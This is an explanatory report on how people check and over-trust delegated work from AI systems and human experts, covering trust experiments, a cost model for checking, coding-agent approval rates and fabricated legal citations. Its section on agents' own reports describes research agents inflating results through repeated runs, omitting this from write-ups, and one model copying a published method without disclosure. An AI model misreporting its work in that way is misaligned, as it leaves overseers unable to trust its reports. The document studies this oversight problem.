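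### Adopting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could choose whether to consult an AI. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their three preregistered studies used seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

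In the first study, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and two-thirds of them had access to GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

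| Condition | Participants' answers right |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% overstates how many people the AI misled, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The table gives a better measure. Access to an AI that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points, averaged over people who consulted it and people who didn't. If the AI affected accuracy only when people consulted it, which they did in 53% of cases, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points. Under the same assumption, an AI that gave correct answers raised accuracy by about 46 points when people consulted it.

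Participants also had good reason to expect right answers, since they probably knew ChatGPT from daily life and could not know that the researchers had sabotaged it. But these answers were unusually easy to check, because anyone can add the price of a bat to the price of a ball. The result is therefore stronger evidence that participants didn't scrutinize the answers than a similar result about medical questions would be.

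Access to the AI also made people more confident in their own answers. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and it did not fall significantly when more of the AI's answers were wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the theory behind the studies, which is that AI is a third system of thought that influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments support the narrower claim that many people accept an AI's answer to a short puzzle without working it out themselves.

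### What raises and lowers over-trust

Feedback is the best-supported remedy. In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, some participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the control group. They also followed more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone and also found that it reduced reliance on a bad adviser.

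Even so, the AI's errors lowered their accuracy at least as much as the control group's. People with feedback and payment got 64% of questions right without the AI and 46% when it was wrong, a loss of 19 points. The control group lost 12 points, falling from 42% to 31%. The first group's accuracy could fall further because they were better at the questions. Each person answered only one question alone, so the difference between the two losses is uncertain.

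The evidence on stakes is weaker because it comes from this one study, which combined payment with feedback, so the payment may have had no effect. The payments were also tiny. Participants in the medical experiment answered health questions that weren't about their own health.

Time pressure did not clearly increase over-trust in the one study that tested it. In Shaw and Nave's second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the AI about as often as participants without a time limit and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). They got fewer questions right, with or without the AI. Among participants who used the AI at least twice, its right answers improved accuracy slightly more under time pressure, because these participants would have done worse alone. A manager in a hurry may therefore be right to rely on a model more,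 provided it is usually accurate.

These studies offer little direct evidence for the expectation that knowledge protects users from over-trust, because none compared experts with novices. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors in it (0.60 against 0.58), but self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers, but in their second, the score did not predict how often people followed the AI. In both studies, people with more general trust in AI followed it more often.

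The evidence that length affects trust in language models comes only from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The effect held across the three models they tested, and they cite similar results for human writing, such as longer peer reviews seeming more informative. The evidence on flattery is even weaker, since Jones and colleagues found only a correlation between flattery and persuasion.

Remedies for over-trust can also cause under-trust, as the low-confidence labels did. People also under-trust some answers that carry no warning. In the control group of Shaw and Nave's second study, people who consulted the AI rejected 20% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly more likely to reject an answer when it was wrong. A model that is underconfident on easy questions could make this worse. If its stated confidence is 80% when its answers are right 92% of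 the time, a manager who sends a lawyer every memo with a stated confidence below 85% will pay for many reviews that find nothing wrong.

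## When people check delegated work, and how well

A manager deciding which memos to send to a lawyer and which to accept unchecked needs to consider how reliable each memo is, how much harm a mistake would do, what the check would cost, and how often the check would find a mistake.

Let *p* be the chance that the work is right, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the detection rate, which is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. If fixing an error costs little once someone has found it, the average costs are:

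cost of accepting = (1 − p) × L

cost of checking = c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Checking is therefore cheaper when

d × (1 − p) × L > c

Suppose 95% of an AI model's legal memos are right, an undetected error costs $2,000, and a lawyer charges $60 to check a memo. Accepting a memo unchecked costs $100 on average. If the lawyer finds 80% of errors, checking costs $60 plus an average of $20 for missed errors, or $80, so the manager should check. If the lawyer finds only 30%, checking costs $60 + $70 = $130, and the manager should accept the memo unchecked. The two options cost the same when the lawyer finds 60%.

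Errors that are harder to find may get less checking, but they can also be a reason not to delegate. If a specialist would write the memo with practically no risk of error for $90 more than the model's memo costs, the manager's better choice depends on the detection rate. With 80% detection, delegating to the model and checking costs $80, so the model is slightly cheaper. With 30% detection, the manager's best option after delegating is to accept the memo without checking, which costs $100 on average, so the specialist is cheaper.

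The rule works best when the manager can apply it to each memo separately. Suppose five memos in every six are routine and 99% reliable, and the sixth is unusual and 75% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%. With 80% detection, checking all six costs an average of $80 per memo, but checking only the unusual one costs about $43. A manager who can tell which memos are doubtful, an ability called discrimination, can therefore almost halve the cost.

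Checking a human assistant can bring benefits that the formula leaves out. An assistant who knows that the manager reads some memos closely may take more care with all of them. If that raised reliability from 95% to 97%, it would save an average of $40 on each unchecked memo and $8 on each memo checked with 80% detection. The assistant may also learn from corrections. Checking a language model brings little of either benefit. Checking either agent adds to its track record, so the first few checks can be worthwhile even when they cost more than the errors they are likely to find.

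### Approving a coding agent's actions

The best data on how people's checking changes with experience comes from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Its earlier default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could also let it work without approval.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the results of an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced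 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the shift as "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that some users may simply have been changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. The interruption rate doesn't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

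Later data gives more reason to suspect that users' attention fades. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these approval requests with an automated check for many customers, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of requests to take an action. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since it would be correct if 97% of the actions were fine.

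A research company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People may read more carefully when a command could delete their work. Even so, a detection rate this low makes approval nearly useless as a safeguard. At 17% detection, reading a request is worthwhile only if the expected loss from approving it blindly is about six times the effort of reading it, and at 5% the loss has to be 20 times the effort.

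Earned trust and fading attention are hard to separate because the same experience can produce both. Fifty harmless requests in a row are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but they don't always justify approving it unread. Suppose reading each command carefully costs 20 cents of a programmer's time and would catch 80% of dangerous commands. Even if only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading is worthwhile whenever a dangerous command would do more than $2,500 of damage. Deleting a company's customer records could easily cost more than that.

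A researcher could find out which process explains the change over hundreds of sessions by planting harmless test errors in work delegated by new and experienced users. If experienced users check less often but catch as many of the serious errors, they have learned where to look, but if they miss more, their attention has faded.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users probably reject some plans because they have a better idea or change their minds, not because the plan contains an error. Plans are also easier to judge than shell commands, because users know what they wanted, and one decision about a plan covers many actions. It would make sense to save approval requests for plans and for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending emails, which students wanted to see before an agent sent them.

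### Checking the agent's own report

A manager can read the agent's summary at the end instead of following each step. This takes much less effort, but the summary can leave out what the manager needs to know.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a new way of training language models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both of which now have successors. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the agents' methods with one that humans had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

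Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 1.5. In its working notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

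The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, even though the methods did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. A manager who verified every sentence could still have come away with the wrong impression. The researchers concluded that a person would have to check all the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

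Human researchers sometimes report only their best results too, and this experiment didn't measure whether agents do it more. But agents leave a complete log, which helps anyone checking their work. Owen and Bye could find the reruns by reading the transcripts, whereas a person who reruns an experiment may leave no trace of it. Reading the log instead of the summary increases two quantities in the rule, the effort a check takes and the chance that it finds a problem.

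Newer models have not removed the need for such checks. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in a later test, but it based its method on a partial copy of the published one without disclosing this. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

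### Doctors and wrong advice

One might expect professionals to catch errors that a manager would miss. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in a study summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had scripted the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating:

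| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The drop probably overstates the harm the AI did, because right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. Without any suggestions, the radiologists would presumably have scored somewhere between their results with right and wrong ones.

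Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with a real language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The training didn't prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

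The doctors with the most to gain from a model's advice may also be the worst at checking it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to confirm independently. This partly fits the checking rule, since a check that takes more effort is less often worth making. But if people trust the answer more because it is hard to check, rather than accepting a known risk, they have confused the difficulty of checking with the reliability of the work.

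The same review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without help. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

Doctors also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The checking rule above ignores this problem. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of the work that was right, and redoing each piece costs *R*, checking costs an extra

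p × f × R

In the manager's example, suppose replacing a good memo costs $300. If the lawyer rejects 5% of good memos, the cost of checking rises from $80 to about $94, still less than the $100 cost of accepting memos unchecked. If the lawyer rejects 10%, it rises to about $109, and the manager would do better without the lawyer. A checker who catches most errors can therefore be worse than no checker if they also reject too many good memos.

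### Court cases that did not exist

Lawyers made a much more avoidable mistake in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in federal court in New York. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it invented several. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief without checking them.

The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. This was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had made up the case. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

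Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a few minutes and almost always reveals whether the case exists. If a lookup costs $10 and missing an invented case costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile unless more than 99.8% of the citations are real. The manager could do the lookup but would need a lawyer to check whether a real case supports the argument, which takes longer and needs more skill.

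LoDuca's mistake was different from Schwartz's because he relied on a colleague. A colleague's record can be a good reason to trust the next brief, but Schwartz had earned his with ordinary legal research and prepared this brief using a new method. A manager who has trusted an assistant's memos for years faces the same problem if the assistant starts writing them with a language model without saying so.

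Courts have treated the duty to check AI as an ordinary duty of supervision. Castel wrote that lawyers may properly get help from junior lawyers, law students and reliable AI tools, but must make sure their filings are accurate. In 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI tools. The court held that lawyers who rely on AI research have the same responsibility as those who rely on a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister.

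That seems right about who should answer for an error, but supervising trainees and AI tools in the same way would be a mistake. A trainee may misread a case or miss a better one, but almost never invents one with judges and quotations. A supervisor who checks an AI tool's work only for the errors trainees usually make will read the reasoning closely and assume the cases exist.

By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 legal cases worldwide involving material that AI had invented. We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the list includes only inventions that somebody noticed. Still, the cases suggest that many people skip a check even when it takes little effort and would almost certainly catch the invention.

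### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Some checks take far less effort when a computer does them. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Once someone has written the test, repeating it after every change takes almost no effort. The manager can test a spreadsheet similarly by entering last year's figures and seeing whether it reproduces last year's known costs.

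Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they catch different errors. Suppose each test finds 30% of errors and costs $5 to run. Three independent tests would find

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

of them. In the manager's example, where accepting unchecked work costs $100, running all three would bring the average cost down to about $49. If all three tests catch the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and the cost is $85. Overlap is likely when the agent that wrote the program also writes its tests. If it has misunderstood the request, the program and the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and every test will pass.

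A machine-checked proof goes further than tests on chosen inputs. A person or an AI states a property in a formal language, for example that a payroll program never pays anyone twice in a month, and then writes a proof that it holds for every input. A proof checker, a separate and fairly small program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author or understand the proof, and fluent prose or a confident tone doesn't affect whether the checker accepts it.

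This nearly eliminates one kind of error, but the proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user wanted. If the payroll rule should have covered each pay period instead of each month, the proof will be valid and the program will still be wrong. A person has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

Suppose that 90% of errors are in the program or the proof, where the checker catches practically all of them, and 10% are in the statement, where a human reader catches 30%. The overall detection rate is

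0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 93%

If reading the statement costs $20 and the other costs are the same as in the memo example, checking reduces the average cost from $100 to $27. Nearly all the remaining errors are mismatches between what the user asked for and what the user wanted.

Experts used to take so long to write these proofs that few projects attempted them. Language models can now write them, as OpenAI's did for many of its mathematical results, so this kind of checking should spread to more work. It makes delegating to a machine more attractive, because the proof checker applies the same standard however unreliable the author is. A manager could accept a valid proof from a model that fails nine times out of ten, as long as the failed attempts take little time and money.

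Most office work allows only partial checks of this kind. Software can confirm that the cases in a legal memo exist, but not that the memo applies them sensibly. Even technical work can run without errors and still be worthless, as the employee-turnover models in Ma and colleagues' experiment were.

### When an AI corrects a human expert

People increasingly get advice from human experts whose work an AI checks. If the AI catches a mistake before it does harm, the client could reasonably trust the expert less, the AI more, or the pair more.

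Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with an adviser. In half of the groups, the adviser failed to notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser then found the error in a rule book, found it by consulting an AI, or heard about it from an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and none had any way to verify it. They then rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7:

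| How the adviser worked | Would use again, no error | Would use again, error | Expertise, no error | Expertise, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 6.38 | 5.37 |
| Consulted an AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 6.13 | 5.20 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.01 | 5.45 |

People trusted the adviser less after an error, and their trust in the AI that caught it did not increase. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three measures. The penalty for an error looks smallest with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out modest differences.

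Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human responsible because the human is the one they deal with. The updating rule offers another explanation, since people who already expect both the adviser and the AI to be right should react more to the adviser's failure than to the AI's success (about 7 points against 2 in the earlier example). A study of this size would easily miss a 2-point rise. The AI also never made a mistake and never explained its corrections, so participants had little else to judge it by.

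In a medical follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and showed them a video of a technician at work. In the error groups, the technician made two mistakes and corrected both, so the scan always succeeded. Mistakes again lowered people's opinion of the human, while trust in the AI and in the team didn't clearly change. When the researchers combined the two studies, they found no sign that the penalty for errors was larger or smaller in medicine.

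In medicine, the way the AI was used did affect how people judged the technician. Averaged across the error and no-error groups, ratings of the technician's expertise were 5.71 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician used a reference book instead. In course advising, the three ratings were nearly equal. The automatic AI made the technician look more skilled, even though the technician performed equally well in all three medical groups.

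One likely reason is that the other two technicians visibly stopped to look something up. A few participants said that asking the AI suggested uncertainty or inexperience, although others saw it as conscientious. If clients rate experts lower for checking in front of them, experts have a reason to check less, or to do it where clients can't see. The results don't show that higher stakes caused the difference, because a scan differs from course advice in many other ways.

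In both studies, participants rated a human they had watched being corrected. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, instead tested whether bank customers follow an AI's advice more when a human has been involved in it. They built a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans, with 73% accuracy on test data. Twenty-seven bankers at a German savings bank saw its risk ratings and then made their own recommendations. The researchers passed the advice to customers, who decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans and had a chance of receiving the real return on one decision. Each of the 130 customers in the analysis saw the adviser described as an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker with no mention of the AI.

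The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. Customers followed that advice 79% of the time when it came from a banker working with an AI and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. Telling customers that a banker was working with an AI didn't significantly change how often they followed the banker's advice.

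The customers had no good reason to think the bankers had improved the AI's advice. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but were no more accurate on average, so the changes must have introduced about as many errors as they removed. A review like this takes effort and has no net benefit, yet a label such as "checked by a human" would still make the advice more persuasive.

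The extra trust helped customers here because following either kind of advice was more profitable than relying on their own judgement, but it would have hurt them if the advice had been bad. Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement mattered more for riskier loans, and concluded from an online experiment that it worked mainly by making people feel more comfortable. One weakness of the bank experiment is that customers were told how accurate the AI was but not how accurate a banker working alone was. In the online experiment, everyone received the same advice, and the results were consistent with those from the bank.

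A manager can also use an AI to check the human assistant's memo. This is cheap, but the assistant may resent it. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026), an article on the psychology site PsyPost, describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 people. Participants imagined that a client had taken their advice and then sought a second opinion. They felt less motivated to work with the client if the second opinion came from an AI than from another human adviser, and they thought the client less competent and less warm.

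These clients were imagined, and an assistant who has worked with the manager for years might not mind the check. An assistant who does mind will put less effort into the next memo. If that lowers the assistant's reliability by one percentage point, and each memo has $2,000 at stake, the manager loses up to $20 per memo on average, depending on how many of the extra errors the AI catches. That could be far more than the AI check costs. The manager might avoid this by having the assistant run the AI check before handing over the memo, and by asking to see the results.
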